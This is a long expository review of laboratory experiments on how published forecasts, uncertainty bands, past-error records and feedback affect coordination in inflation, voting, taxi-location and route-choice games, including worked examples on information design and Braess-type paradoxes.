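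Participants earn more for accurate predictions. To predict the next period's inflation, they have to work out what the median participant will predict in that period. This makes the experiment a coordination game, and a published projection gives everybody something to coordinate on. The experiment's automated central bank calculates its projection by assuming that all participants use the equations and the current shock correctly. If the others follow the projection, the best response is to follow it too. Participants know the equations and could work out the same figures themselves, but without a projection most rely on past inflation.

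### A number with and without a band

Rholes and Petersen ran their experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada with 126 people in groups and 119 people alone. Each person playing alone had a separate economy, in which their own predictions replaced the median. Everyone played two runs of 30 periods with one of three displays: no projection, the bank's projection for the next five periods as a row of dots, or the same dots inside a shaded band. The instructions said the band would contain actual inflation about 66% of the time.

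The table shows results for predictions one period ahead. Disagreement is the standard deviation of participants' predictions. The first three measures are in basis points.

| | No projection | Single number | Number and band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups: disagreement | 32 | 17 | 21 |
| Groups: error participants expected | 27 | 17 | 30 |
| Groups: error they made | 36 | 31 | 34 |
| Groups: within 5 points of the bank's projection | 15% | 41% | 34% |
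| Alone: disagreement | 74 | 66 | 65 |
| Alone: error participants expected | 23 | 19 | 24 |
| Alone: error they made | 43 | 37 | 36 |
| Alone: within 5 points of the bank's projection | 11% | 36% | 23% |

In groups, the single number nearly halved disagreement. Disagreement was 4 points higher with the band than with the number alone, but the difference was not significant. For predictions two periods ahead, it was about 6 points higher, which was significant only at the 10% level. The band also increased errors by about 3 points for both sets of predictions, again significant only at the 10% level. Inflation was no more stable with either display than with no projection, although a test with six groups per display could easily miss a modest effect.

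Beginners did better with the single number. In the first run, 86% of group participants who saw only the number made predictions that looked rational, compared with 57% of those who also saw the band. This gap had closed by the second run.

The band had its clearest effect on participants' confidence. Group participants who saw only the number expected to be off by 17 points, while those who also saw the band expected to be off by 30. This extra uncertainty was justified, although Rholes and Petersen count it as a drawback. Those who saw only the number missed by 31 points on average, nearly twice what they expected, while those who also saw the band missed by 34. The experiment also paid participants more for stating a narrower margin of error, as long as inflation fell inside it. If errors follow a normal curve, a margin of about 35 points would have earned the most with or without the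 band, so participants who saw only the number set their margins too narrow to maximize their earnings.

The argument from predictability is that the band does harm by making other people harder to predict, and it needs more evidence than this. The comparison with people playing alone gives it some support. The band raised the expected error by 13 points in groups, but by only 4 or 5 points among people playing alone, which was not significant. People in groups may have wondered whether the others would still follow the projection. If so, they worried too much, since the others' predictions were only slightly more scattered.

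Rholes and Petersen also conclude that projections work mainly as a coordination device, because groups used them more than people alone did. Their figures support this better for the band than for the single number. Without a projection, predictions made in groups were already about 4 percentage points more likely than predictions made alone to match the figure the bank would have published. With the single number, the gap was still about 4 points in their statistical model, but with the band it was about 9. The wish to stay close to others therefore seems to have mattered most when the display showed uncertainty, and to have offset part of the band's effect.

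Showing uncertainty seems to do little harm in surveys of households, who aren't playing against one another. In *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, Kostyshyna and Petersen (2024) gave people inflation statistics with or without a measure of uncertainty. Adding this measure didn't change how much inflation people expected or how unsure they were, though they put more probability near the ranges they had seen.

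The band in the laboratory may also have been too wide. Rholes and Petersen write that a rational participant would expect an error of 113 basis points, but this is the size of a typical shock to demand. When people predict rationally, only about a quarter of a new shock reaches inflation, so a typical error would be about 28 points. In the experiment, 99% of group predictions fell inside the band, and the share was nearly the same in groups that never saw it. Those groups' predictions were too scattered for a band of 28 points on either side to contain that many. If the band was much wider than the real uncertainty, we can learn less from the experiment about what an accurate band would do.

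### Which number to show

A single number can coordinate people only if they can use it. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, tested this with 168 students in 24 groups of seven. Participants predicted next period's inflation and output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and its normal level. Six groups saw no projection. The others saw one of three kinds:

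- A projection of interest rates, from which participants had to work out what it implied for inflation and output.
- Projections of inflation and output that assumed rational predictions.
- Projections of inflation and output that assumed people gave equal weight to the previous period's figures and to a rational prediction. The researchers call these adaptive.

All three projections had a band around the central line, so this experiment can't compare a number alone with a number inside a band. It does show that people can still use the central number when there is a band around it. With the rational projections, 38% of inflation predictions were within 5 basis points of the bank's figure, compared with 11% in groups that saw no projection. With the interest rate projection, the share was only 13%.

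In the second run, inflation in groups with no projection was 1.5 times as variable as it would have been if everyone had predicted rationally. The rational projections reduced this ratio to 1.04. They also narrowed disagreement about the output gap from 175 basis points to 48, but did not consistently reduce disagreement about inflation or make people's predictions significantly more accurate.

The adaptive projections were also popular, matching more than 40% of inflation predictions, but they made inflation 2.4 times as variable as the rational benchmark. The median error in predicting inflation rose from about 29 basis points to more than 45. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen had included these projections because they expected them to describe behaviour more realistically and so be more credible. But even if most of the group follows an adaptive projection, an individual does better by predicting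 larger swings in inflation. Some participants did so, which made inflation swing more. Getting people to use the same forecast therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even when they gain from coordinating.

Large misses made participants less likely to use the interest rate projection and the adaptive inflation projection, but had no significant effect on their use of the rational projections. By contrast, McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, found that people predicting alone were quick to discount a forecaster after recent misses. The difference may arise because, in a group, a forecast that has just missed is still worth following if everyone else is going to follow it. But the rational projections also missed inflation by less than half as much as the adaptive ones (24 basis points compared with 56), so participants had less reason to stop using them.

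Coordination also depends on enough people using the forecast from the start. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen describe earlier experiments in which interest rate projections steadied inflation in some groups, but confused participants and made expectations less stable when only a few people used them at first. Kryvtsov and Petersen (2020), in *Central Bank Communication that Works*, found that announcing past interest rate changes steadied people's predictions more than forward-looking announcements did, so a simple fact that everyone can interpret may sometimes be the most useful thing to display.

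### Election forecasts and the decision to vote

Election forecasts also influence people whose choices affect one another, because a vote matters more when the race is close. Forecasters can publish a candidate's expected share of the vote or chance of winning. For the same small lead, the chance of winning is much further from 50% than the vote share is. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how each figure affects people's beliefs and their willingness to vote.

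In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race between candidate A, who shared most of their views, and candidate B. They saw A's projected vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. Half of those who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

People who saw a chance of winning were 7% more certain about who would win than people who saw a vote share. They also expected a more lopsided result. People who saw a forecast of 55% of the vote for A expected A to get 56.5%, while those who saw the supposedly equivalent 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6%. Some people confused the two figures, and 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave almost exactly that number as the vote share.

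The margin of error made no difference to people's certainty or to their judgements of the race. The two forecasts, vote share and chance of winning, weren't equivalent. If A is forecast to get 55% of the vote with a margin of 2 points, and the margin covers 95% of the possible results, then A is almost certain to win. For A's chance of winning to be 87%, the margin would have to be nearly 9 points. People who saw the vote share with its margin therefore had reason to be more certain of the result than those who saw 87%, but they were less certain.

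In the second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, and voting for their team cost $1. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, without a margin of error. The researchers had chosen both figures at random, but the players thought the figures came from a poll of players.

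When the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1). When it was 40 points away, voting fell by 6.9 points (interval 3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but it never differed from 50% by more than 10 points, so the experiment could hardly have detected one. The estimated drop in voting for each point away from even was similar for vote shares (0.13 points) and chances of winning (0.17 points). Showing a chance of winning may discourage voters mainly because a small lead in vote share can put the chance of winning far from even.

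This was a poor test of whether showing uncertainty does harm. A chance of winning expresses uncertainty about who will win, but it is a single number that hides the range of possible vote shares. It discouraged voting most when it made the result look settled. Westwood and colleagues cite similar evidence from real elections in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. The closest thing to an uncertainty display in the first experiment was the vote share with a margin of error, which neither helped nor hurt. The confusion between the two figures also counts against the third premise, because a single clear number meant different things to different readers.

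Lower turnout saved the players money overall. With two teams of equal size, the winners' gains cancel out the losers' losses, and every vote reduces the players' total earnings by $1. Voting was rarely worthwhile for an individual either. Winning paid $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which is very unlikely with dozens of players. But players don't seem to have worked this out. In a follow-up experiment, telling them that the group had anywhere from about 32 to 512 members didn't change how they responded to the forecast. In a real election, turnout matters for reasons that this game leaves out.

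### When everyone reacts the same way

The main objection to the argument from predictability is that it suits coordination games much better than congestion games. Participants in the inflation experiments have a reason to follow the projection if they expect the others to, but a taxi driver who expects other drivers to follow the screen has a reason to go somewhere else. If all the drivers read the screen and respond to it in the same way, they will end up in the same district.

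In the two-location game, if everyone reads a forecast of 20% at A as exactly 20% and believes it, they will all go there and earn 10 points each. Now suppose their impressions of the forecast differ slightly, as they might after watching different frames of a hypothetical outcome plot. The impressions average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About two-thirds of people will think the share at A is below the switching point of 22% and go there, while the rest go to B. The forecast is still badly wrong, but the average payoff is now about 33 points, roughly what the crowd would earn at the Nash equilibrium.

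With this variation, a published forecast can also come true, because the share at A now changes gradually with the forecast instead of jumping at 22%. If the screen shows 25.5%, about 25.5% of the crowd will go to A, and people will earn 34.5 points on average.

This invented example favors scattered impressions because an even split is close to the best one for the group. Even if people ignored the screen and split evenly, they would earn 37.5 points on average. If A had room for only a twentieth of the crowd, an even split would leave most of the people at A with nothing. In a congestion game, people need to react differently from one another and in the right proportions, and an uncertainty display doesn't guarantee this. We can't tell from the inflation experiments which display would do better on a taxi company's screen, because participants in those experiments gained by making similar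 choices.

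## The case for showing people how past forecasts turned out

A third view is that the company should show how its earlier forecasts turned out, because drivers who can't tell how others will read the screen can still see afterwards what they did. An uncertainty display tells drivers that the forecast may miss, but a record of past errors also shows them how far it usually misses and in which direction.

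Suppose the screen in the two-location game shows a forecast of 15% at A every day, and every day 35% of the crowd goes there. Someone who believes the forecast goes to A expecting 35.5 points and gets 29.5, when B would have given them 41. Showing a range of 5% to 25% around the forecast wouldn't help, because A would still look better on average. But someone who has seen the forecast come out 20 percentage points too low for several days can add 20 percentage points to the next one and go to B, which makes the forecast as useful to them as a perfect one.

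This correction helps only if few people make it. If 13% of the crowd made it and moved from A to B, the two locations would be about equally good, and if more people moved, A would be the better choice again. The company also has to keep making the same mistake. With the invented crowd from the first section, the first forecast was 27 points too low, but the retrained one, 49%, was 13 points too high. Anyone who added 27 points to the second forecast would expect 76% at A and be much further off than someone who trusted the displayed forecast.

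Most experiments on feedback have no forecast on the screen. Researchers vary what people learn about past outcomes, and people make their own predictions from that. The results can show whether such information helps people choose well against others, but not how well people correct a faulty forecast. (The taxi experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which a later section covers, combines a forecast with full feedback.)

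### Learning without seeing the other option

Choice-only feedback doesn't show people the other options' payoffs or whether a forecast was too high or too low, but they can sometimes work these out. Someone who earns 29.5 points at A and knows the payoff formula can calculate that 35% of the crowd was there.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, compare two models of how people learn with and without knowing what the option they didn't choose would have paid. In both, a player keeps a running score for each option and is more likely to choose the one with the higher score. Under simple reinforcement, the player adds each payoff to the score of the option that earned it. Under hypothetical reinforcement, the player also adds the forgone payoff to the other option's score.

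In their market entry game, staying out paid $8 and entering paid

8 + 2 × (2.1 − m) dollars,

where m is the number of entrants. Two entrants therefore earned $8.20 each, and three earned $6.20 each. A player who stayed out while two others entered should add $6.20 to the score for entering, because one more entrant would have made three. The $8.20 that the entrants received is the wrong figure to learn from, although it is the one that a display of past earnings would show.

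Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six students play this game for 100 rounds. Three groups got choice-only feedback and didn't know they were playing against other people. Three knew the payoff rules and got full feedback, which gave the number of entrants and what each option had paid. The last three also saw each of the other players' choices, listed by player number.

| | Choice-only feedback | Full feedback | Full feedback and each player's choice |
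|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants | 1.89 | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| Average payoff, all rounds | $7.82 | $7.60 | $7.75 |
| Average payoff, last 10 rounds | $7.98 | $7.42 | $8.02 |

Over the whole game, players with full feedback earned significantly less than players with choice-only feedback, who knew only their own results. Players with full feedback made decisions that depended on what entering would have paid in rounds when they stayed out, while players with choice-only feedback relied on what they had earned themselves. But several players with full feedback could see the same opportunity at once. When at most one player had entered the round before, those who could see this entered 30% to 40% of the time, more often than players with choice-only feedback.

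Seeing who had entered helped groups settle who would enter and who would stay out. In two of the three groups with this information, the same two players eventually entered every round while the other four stayed out, which is a Nash equilibrium. One group did this from round 54 to the end, and the other did it for the last 15 rounds. Neither learning model predicts any benefit from knowing who entered, because a player's payoff depends only on how many others enter. Players may have found it easier to stay out when they could see that the same two people kept entering. But there were only three groups per treatment, and a taxi driver could hardly keep track of thousands of other drivers.

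### Six drivers and two routes

A larger experiment followed the effects of feedback over time. Charles Noussair and Liang Qiao published it in *Management Science* in 2026 as *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, and their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give the full design. In each period, six drivers chose between two routes. Route a cost each of its drivers one point for every driver on it, and the narrower route b cost two points for every driver on it. With n drivers on route a, the average cost is

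[n² + 2(6 − n)²] / 6 = 4 + ½(n − 4)².

The average is lowest, at 4 points, when four drivers take a and two take b. This split is also a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who changed route would incur 5 or 6 points instead of 4. One driver too many on either route raises the average to 4.5. The drivers therefore only have to settle who takes which route. If each driver independently took route a with probability two-thirds, the average would be 4.67.

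Drivers earned a "travel value" minus the cost of their route. The computer drew the travel value at random, between 6 and 16 points, for each driver in each period. Uninformed drivers saw only what they had earned, so they couldn't tell whether low earnings came from a crowded route or a low travel value. Informed drivers also saw the cost of their route and the number of drivers on each route, and could look back at these figures for every earlier period.

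The experiment had 48 groups, 36 in China and 12 in the United States. Each group played 40 periods with nobody informed, 40 with three of the six drivers informed and 40 with everybody informed, in an order that varied between groups. The table shows average costs with nobody informed and with three drivers informed.

| | Nobody informed | Half informed | Everybody informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 10 | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.72 |
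| Periods 31 to 40 | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.34 |
| All 40 periods | 4.58 | 4.52 | 4.51 |

Compared with informing nobody, informing everybody raised costs at first and lowered them later. Both differences were statistically significant, but they roughly cancelled out, leaving no significant difference over all 40 periods. Costs fell because the groups became steadier. The standard deviation of the number of drivers on route a fell from 1.15 in the first ten periods to 0.82 in the last ten with everybody informed, but hardly changed with nobody informed.

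The table leaves out the third part because earlier experience affected its results. Groups that played without information in the third part had an average cost of 4.38, compared with 4.59 for groups that did so in the first part. The groups in the third part had already played 80 periods together with at least some drivers informed, and they may have kept to a division of routes they had found while they could see the traffic. Practice alone is a less likely explanation, since costs didn't fall significantly when the other two treatments came later.

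The later gain is clearest in the Chinese groups. Over all three parts, their costs in the last ten periods were 4.30 when everybody was informed and 4.49 when nobody was. The American groups' costs were 4.48 and 4.52, not a significant difference, and these groups did best when half of the drivers were informed.

When only half of the drivers had the information, it also helped those drivers individually, but again only with time. In the first ten periods, informed and uninformed drivers paid almost the same. In the last ten, informed drivers paid 4.37 and uninformed drivers 4.48. Both kinds of learning model that Noussair and Qiao tested had predicted that informed drivers would pay more.

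### Choosing from a few remembered trips

In the model that best described how drivers switched between routes, each driver picks a few past periods at random, works out which route would have had the higher average payoff in those periods, and takes it.

Suppose that three of the other five drivers took route a in half of the past periods, and four did in the other half. When three did, this driver would have lost 4 points on a and 6 on b. When four did, the driver would have lost 5 on a and 4 on b. Route a is better on average, with a loss of 4.5 points compared with 5. But a quarter of the time, a driver who samples two past periods will pick two in which b was better, and so will take b, even if the traffic pattern never changes.

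An informed driver in this model compares both routes over the same periods, so the travel value makes no difference to the comparison. An uninformed driver has to compare the periods when they took route a with the periods when they took route b. If the travel values happened to be high on the route b trips, route b will look better even if it was more crowded.

In the best-fitting version, each driver sampled at most two or three periods. Its error score was 1.8 in the data from the first part, compared with 9.8 for EWA-lite, a more elaborate model in which people gradually adjust how attractive each option seems. Informed drivers had a table of every earlier period on their screens, yet they behaved as if they consulted only a few rows. A company that publishes a long list of past errors therefore can't assume that people will use the whole list.

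In EWA-lite, guessing at missing information can also mislead people. The model assumes that uninformed drivers treat every traffic pattern consistent with their earnings as equally likely. A driver on route a concludes that b would have been better only after earning less than 3 points, while a driver on b concludes that a would have been better after earning anything up to 8. Over time, this should draw too many uninformed drivers onto route a. In the experiment, however, groups with nobody informed averaged almost exactly four drivers there.

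The small-sample model describes the switching well, but it doesn't fully explain why information became useful. In Noussair and Qiao's simulations of a version with a fixed sample size, information lowers costs in the later periods only if drivers sample at least 13 periods, far more than the two or three that fit the data. Fitting the treatments separately helps to explain this gap, because drivers seem to have sampled up to four periods when everybody was informed but only one when nobody was.

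### Seeing what the other road would have cost

Noussair and Qiao's informed drivers learned several things at once. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) varied only whether participants learned the travel time on the road they had not taken. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. At equilibrium, 12 take the main road and 6 take the side road. Participants knew that the main road was faster when both roads carried the same number of cars, but they did not know the formula for travel times.

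People who saw both travel times changed road less. On average, 4.3 of the 18 changed in each period, compared with 4.8 of those who saw only their own time. The number on the side road also fluctuated slightly less, and average payoffs were significantly higher. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who saw only their own time sometimes changed road just to learn the other road's travel time, which people who saw both had no need to do.

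*Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network* (2011) reports the opposite result. In that experiment, random incidents reduced road capacity, and some participants got real-time news of them. Showing people the travel times of routes they had not taken made travel slower and less reliable overall. Giving people real-time news without the other routes' times worked best. Seeing those times made people switch routes more if they had no real-time news, and less if they did.

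The two results may differ because past travel times were a better guide to future ones in one experiment than in the other. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, only the drivers' choices changed from one period to the next, so the last travel time on the other road was a fair guide to the next. Where incidents come and go, a fast trip on the other road today may be a poor guide to tomorrow's. The 2011 experiment also calculated travel times from the traffic in the previous round, so what people saw was already out of date. For a taxi company, this suggests that a record of past forecast errors will help more when the errors come from drivers' habits than when they come from rain or a cancelled concert.

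People also seek out missing information when they decide alone. In *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information*, Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) gave 83 students a choice between a safe payoff of 92 points and a changing market payoff that averaged 100. The students could switch every half second, and nobody's choice affected anyone else. About half always saw the market payoff, while the others saw it only when they were in the market.

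Those who always saw the payoff stayed out 39% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The researchers had predicted the reverse, and concluded that people stayed in the market partly to keep watching it. When the market paid less than the safe option, people who always saw the payoff stayed out 58% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. But they also stayed out more often when the market paid more, and both groups earned about 95% of the maximum possible. In a congestion game, people who entered a market just to watch it would also make it more crowded.

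### Chasing the last outcome

Full feedback could also make a crowd less stable. Suppose everybody in the two-location game goes wherever they would have earned more in the last round. If they are all at A, they each earn 10 points and learn that they would have earned 80 at B, so they all go there next. At B they each earn 20 and learn that they would have earned 40 at A, so they all go back. They average 15 points, less than half of what they would earn at the Nash equilibrium.

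*The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers' Route Choice Behaviors* cites many experiments in which people choosing alone between two uncertain options gave recent results extra weight. In games, some people do the opposite. Selten and colleagues classed 14% of their participants as contrary responders, who tended to leave a road after a good payoff, perhaps because they expected it to attract a crowd. Another 44% were direct responders, who tended to stay after a good payoff and change road after a bad one. The rest had no strong tendency either way.

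If many people chase the last outcome, those who do the opposite should do better, and *Contrarians do better* (Meneguzzer, 2019) found that they did in a repeated route-choice experiment. This advantage should shrink as more people adopt the strategy. Frequent switching was correlated with lower earnings, both in the sessions run by Selten and colleagues and in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014). The correlation doesn't show that switching lowered earnings, since people may have switched more because they were doing badly.

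Whether full feedback increases the chasing matters more for the choice of display. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, it didn't. Their index of direct responding, which runs from −1 to +1, averaged 0.28 whether or not people saw the other road's travel time. Noussair and Qiao likewise found that giving drivers more information only mildly affected how often groups over-reacted or under-reacted to a difference in cost between the routes.

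If many drivers in the first part of the experiment were switching to the cheaper route, it should often have become the more expensive one in the next period. In the first ten periods, this happened 22% of the time when everybody was informed and 20% when nobody was. In the last ten, it happened 12% of the time when everybody was informed and 19% when nobody was.

The groups differed more in how often they kept the best split, where no driver could gain by moving, once they had reached it. At first, fully informed groups kept it in the next period about a quarter of the time, but by the last ten periods they kept it about 70% of the time. Groups with nobody informed kept it about a third of the time throughout. With full feedback, drivers can see that they have reached the best split, but they seem to need practice before they trust one another to stick to it.

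The best evidence for the objection is the 2011 experiment, in which people without real-time news switched routes more when they saw the other routes' times. A designer might respond by showing an average of past errors instead of the latest one. This would suit people who consult only a few past periods, and in Noussair and Qiao's simulations costs fell as drivers sampled more periods. But each simulated driver drew a separate sample. If everyone acted on the same published average, they might all move together, so the simulations don't show that publishing one would work.

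### How long the benefits take

If each of the 40 periods in Noussair and Qiao's experiment were one working day's commute, the experiment would take about two months. The early loss would last about two weeks, and a company that tested full feedback for only that long would probably reject it.

Effects of information that seem important at first can also disappear with experience. Chernulich and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Grosskopf and colleagues in which seeing the payoffs of options they had not chosen made people take more risks, but only until they gained experience. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information on Driver Route Choice Behavior*, which tested drivers on real roads, found that two types of travel-time information led to different behaviour only until the drivers knew the routes well.

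More time doesn't always bring stability, though. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, traffic was still fluctuating in every session after 200 periods, even when people saw both travel times. Their groups had 18 people, three times as many as Noussair and Qiao's, and larger groups may find it harder to settle who goes where.

In both experiments, the same people also met in every period and the roads never changed. A taxi company's drivers come and go, and the company may update its forecasting model every week. If drivers have to relearn after each change, they may keep facing the early disadvantage of full feedback and seldom reach the later gain.

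## The case for judging a display by the group's outcome

The arguments so far ask which display helps a person choose well. Traffic theorists ask instead how long everyone's journey takes once they have all reacted to the display. So do information designers, who study what a well-informed planner should tell people in order to influence their choices. The answers can differ, because information that helps one driver can hurt every driver if they all have it. (A later section gives the taxi experiment's results for welfare.)

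### When good news fills the road

Suppose commuters can take a highway or a side road, and the highway is in good condition on half the days. If x is the share of drivers on the highway, the highway takes 10 + 20x minutes on good days and 30 + 20x minutes on bad days. The side road takes 30 minutes if no more than half the drivers use it, and 3 minutes longer for each tenth of drivers above half.

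Without a report on conditions, half the drivers take each road, and both roads take 30 minutes on average. The table compares the equilibrium with and without a report that everyone can see.

| | Share on highway | Highway (minutes) | Side road (minutes) | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report, good day | 50% | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| No report, bad day | 50% | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Report, good day | 100% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
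| Report, bad day | 30% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Giving every driver the report raises the average journey from 30 minutes to 33. On good days, drivers crowd onto the highway until it is no faster than the side road. On bad days, they overload the side road. But if only one driver had the report, that driver would take the highway on good days and the side road on bad days, and average 25 minutes. A company that tested the report on a few drivers would therefore find that it saved them 5 minutes a day, and would discover the 3-minute increase only after releasing it to everybody.

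The report would do no harm on average if the side road slowed down at a steady rate as traffic grew, instead of only once it was more than half full.

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested a similar prediction in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*. In their model, telling drivers about conditions raises average travel costs if one route is shorter, if costs rise faster and faster with traffic, and if both routes are always good or bad together. When conditions on the two routes vary independently, the information lowers costs, probably because drivers can avoid a bad route by taking a good one. Laboratory participants chose between two such routes for 80 rounds per treatment, and their costs changed in the predicted directions.

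### News about a shortcut

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that building a new road can make everyone's journey slower. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested whether giving drivers information about an existing road can also make everyone's journey worse. Twelve groups of 12 people travelled from A to D, through either B or C. The roads from A to C and from B to D cost each driver one unit for every driver on that road, while the roads from A to B and from C to D always cost 10. A shortcut from C to B cost 1 unit in 80% of rounds and 20 units in the rest, when there had been an accident. Each group played 20 rounds without information about the shortcut and 20 in which drivers who reached C learned whether it was clear.

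Without news about whether the shortcut is clear, taking it isn't worth the risk. At equilibrium, six drivers take each of the other routes, at a cost of 16 units per driver. With news, drivers can take the shortcut whenever it is clear, but it uses both of the roads that slow down with traffic, so the average cost at equilibrium rises to 18 units.

In the experiment, a group's total cost rose from 210.6 units without news to 219.2 with it, or from 17.6 to 18.3 per driver. It rose in 11 of the 12 groups. The increase was smaller than predicted because nearly two drivers per round risked the shortcut even without news. They seem to have learned not to, and in the last three rounds of each treatment the totals were 194.8 without news and 219.3 with it.

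Practice therefore made the news more harmful. Noussair and Qiao found the opposite in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, where drivers who learned to play the equilibrium saved time because it was also the best split for the group. Here, the equilibrium with news is worse than the one without it.

The news did make journeys more predictable. The standard deviation of a group's total cost fell from 24.9 units to 15.5, and costs in rounds with an accident were generally lower. Someone who cares more about avoiding very late arrivals than about the average might still want drivers to have the news.

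### Where more information can't hurt the people who get it

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study drivers who know only some of the roads. Each driver takes the fastest route they know. The paradox occurs if only one group learns about more roads and that group's journeys become slower.

In one example, drivers can go through a town or around it on a bypass. Two roads lead into the town and two lead out. There are two groups of drivers, and both know the bypass, but each knows only one road in and one road out, which the other group doesn't know. The first group knows the slower road in. At first, every journey takes 2.5 units of time. When the first group learns about the faster road in, some of its drivers use it and slow it down. The second group then moves to the bypass, which more than half of the first group still uses, and every journey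 takes 2.75 units.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox can't occur on a network made of sections joined end to end, if every route through a section includes at least one road that no other route through that section uses. On any other network, some set of travel times and some division of knowledge will produce it. The network with the town doesn't meet this condition because every road through the town belongs to two routes. It would without the bypass, because the roads in and the roads out would be separate sections.

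Learning about more roads is harmless on more networks if everyone else already knows all the roads and the last group learns about all of them at once. That group can't end up worse off on any network built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side, including the town and its bypass. But Acemoglu and colleagues think few real road networks meet the stricter condition, so the paradox is hard to rule out in practice.

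The theorem rules out slower journeys only for the people who get the information, and the others may still have them. It also applies only to information about which roads exist. Two roads side by side always pass the test, yet in the highway example a report on conditions slows everybody down.

### Drivers who guard against the worst

If accurate information can do harm, some uncertainty might help. *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) studies drivers who all see the same traffic figure for each road but think the true figure could be up to r times higher or lower. With r = 2, a report of 100 cars means anywhere from 50 to 200. The drivers don't attach probabilities to these values. They choose the road whose worst case is least bad.

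In the two-location game from the first section, this means comparing 40 − 30rp at A with 80 − 60r(1 − p) at B. If r = 1, people are certain of the figures, and the two are equal at the Nash equilibrium, where two-ninths of the crowd go to A. If r = 2, they are equal at four-ninths, the split with the highest welfare. (The worst case at B is then more people than the whole crowd, which the model allows because people may not know how many others there are.)

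When delay rises at a steady rate with traffic, the total delay a driver causes others equals the delay that driver suffers from congestion. A driver who imagines twice the traffic therefore acts as if they were paying an ideal toll for the delay they cause others.

Without uncertainty, total travel cost at equilibrium can be up to 4/3 times the lowest possible. Meir and Parkes show that this worst-case ratio falls to 1 as r rises to 2. It then grows again because drivers avoid busy roads too much, and at r = 4 it is back to at least 4/3.

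More uncertainty is needed if drivers minimise regret, which is how much worse their road could be than the alternative. These drivers consider both the highest possible traffic on their own road and the lowest possible traffic on the other. With two roads, this has the same effect as multiplying the traffic by (r + 1/r)/2 instead of r. That factor is only 1.25 when r = 2, and it reaches 2 when r = 2 + √3, or about 3.7. Meir and Parkes prove that this is the best value only for pairs of roads where one always takes the same time.

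These results don't by themselves justify displays with wide ranges. Meir and Parkes point out that nobody can set r for the drivers, because it reflects what the drivers believe. They also didn't test the model on people. Drivers who care only about the average would ignore the range, and a company that exaggerated the range to make drivers cautious would be misleading them.

### Telling different people different things

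An information designer can also send different people different messages. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) favours sending private signals to drivers' own devices because public information, such as road signs, is known to be inefficient. Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, show that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, adapted their model for an experiment with groups of five.

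Each of five people chooses A or B. A gives 30 points in a good round and 10 in a bad one, and good and bad rounds are equally likely. B gives 30 − 5X, where X is the number of people who choose it. If nobody knows which kind of round it is, two people choose B in equilibrium, and the group earns 100 points on average. If everybody knows, they all choose A in good rounds and the group earns 150. In bad rounds, in the equilibrium that Lu uses, four choose B and the group earns 50. That is still 100 on average, so telling everyone does not raise the group's earnings.

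The group would do best, averaging 110 points, if nobody chose B in good rounds and two people chose it in bad rounds. A planner can aim for this by recommending A to everyone in good rounds. In bad rounds, the planner recommends B to two people chosen at random and A to the other three.

Anyone told to choose B knows that the round is bad and does better by following the advice. Someone told to choose A can work out that the round is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/5) = 62.5%. If the others follow their recommendations, this person earns an average of 22.5 points from A and 21.25 from B, so following the advice is best. The three people told to choose A in a bad round follow the advice only because they can't tell that the round is bad.

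The planner also has to know what people believe. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) studies drivers whose beliefs about road conditions differ from those the planner assumed. In Lu's game, someone who thinks that fewer than 37.5% of rounds are good should ignore a recommendation to choose A. Hu and Ferguson show that a planner can avoid this problem by recommending what people would do at equilibrium if they knew the conditions. This is safe whatever people believe, but in Lu's game it would give up the whole gain.

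### Recommendations against a tax

Lu's 170 participants first played ten rounds without any intervention, in groups that changed every round. For the next ten, half received the recommendations and the other half paid a tax of 5 points whenever they chose B. The last column below is calculated from Lu's figures for how many people chose B. It gives both kinds of round equal weight and counts the tax as money returned to the group.

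| | People at B, good rounds | People at B, bad rounds | Group's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 1.90 | 1.73 | 95 |
| With recommendations | 1.28 | 2.49 | 101 |
| Before the tax | 1.85 | 2.00 | 96 |
| With the tax | 1.33 | 1.38 | 101 |
| Best possible | 0 | 2 | 110 |

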